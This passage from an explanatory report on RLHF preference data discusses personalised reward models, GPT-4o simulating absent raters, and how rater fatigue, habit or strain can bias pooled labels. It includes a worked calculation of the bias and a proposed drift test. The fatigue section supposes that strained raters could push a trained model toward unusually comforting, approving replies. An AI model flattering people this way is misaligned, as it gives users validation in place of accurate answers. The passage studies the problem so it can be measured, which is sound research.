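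Later researchers deliberately used this ability to learn habits. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) gives a model a representation of each annotator. PRISM-X tested a related method on conversational AI. The team trained a language model on PRISM ratings, giving it each participant's profile along with their question. Each profile was a learned mixture of components shared by everyone. A comparison model learned from the same ratings without profiles.

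When the 530 participants returned, they talked to both models and the original, untrained one without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the model trained on pooled ratings 4.33 points above the original and the personalised one 5.78 points above it. The personal profiles therefore added about 1.5 points, and three quarters of the personalised model's improvement came from the pooled ratings alone.

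This could mean that people's tastes are fairly similar, or that a few conversations per person are too little to learn from. In either case, profiles do little for people who are missing from the data, because someone without a profile gets a generic one learned from those who contributed. If people with a certain view left before rating anything, the generic profile would underrepresent that view too.

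A developer might try to fill such gaps with simulated people. Kirk and colleagues asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to play each participant using that person's background and stated values. When shown the real conversations, it picked the person's favourite of four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated raters almost reproduced the four models' average scores but reversed the top two.

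Simulated raters might support a rough comparison when many people are missing, but they were poor at predicting individuals. Simulations of people who left early, whom an organiser most wants to replace, would be the hardest to check because those people gave few real answers to compare with.

### Fatigue and habit among those who stay

Caps, weights and personal profiles usually treat a person's standard as fixed. But someone who labels for months may get tired, get used to a certain style, or be affected by upsetting material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such changes. They focus on psychological strain and suggest that distressed raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and approval.

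Their basic calculation also works for fatigue and habit. If a share *f* of the labels comes from people in an altered state, and that state changes their preference for an answer by *δ*, the pooled preference changes by

*f* × *δ*

If 20% of labels are affected, and the share of those labels favouring one of two evenly matched answers rises by 15 percentage points, that answer's overall share rises from 50% to 53%. This is a score gap of 0.12 in the Bradley–Terry formula. With the training strength used in the earlier example, the finished model would choose that answer 77% of the time instead of 50%.

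When a few people contribute most of the labels, *f* can be large. In the invented pool, 72% of labels came after a contributor's first 20. If everyone's support for X fell by 5 points after their first 20 labels, the pooled figure would fall by 3.6 points. Keeping only each person's first 20 labels would remove this error, but keeping a random 20 of a person's 100 labels would leave most of it.

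Adding more people doesn't remove a drift they all share. Labellers who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material may drift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members, and are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The average error stays the same but is harder to measure. Agreement checks would miss the shared drift because everyone drifts together, and so would a test set labelled by the same people.

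All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any raters, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation rather than preference labelling. They plan a pilot that would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness, to three versions of one language model and look for unusually comforting replies. The pilot would test whether their measures of writing style are reliable, but not whether strained raters caused the style, which would take individual rating histories or a controlled experiment.

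The evidence on people who stay is indirect. Arena's returning voters became more likely to reject both answers, though better AI models may have raised their expectations. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the statement of preferences they had written two years earlier still described what they wanted, even though the share using AI every day had risen from 5% to 32%. But it is easy to agree with one's own old statement, and 47% chose to edit theirs. These participants had done only about an hour of rating in 2023, so their answers are weak evidence about the effects of labelling every day.

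A labelling company could test for drift by showing labellers some of the same items in their first week and again months later. It would also need to test new recruits on those items at both times, in case public expectations had changed. To separate fatigue from habit, it could randomly assign some long-serving labellers to a week of paid leave before the second test. If the rested group's answers had drifted less than those of colleagues who kept working, fatigue would be a likely cause. If both groups had drifted equally while the new recruits' answers stayed the same, habit would be more likely.
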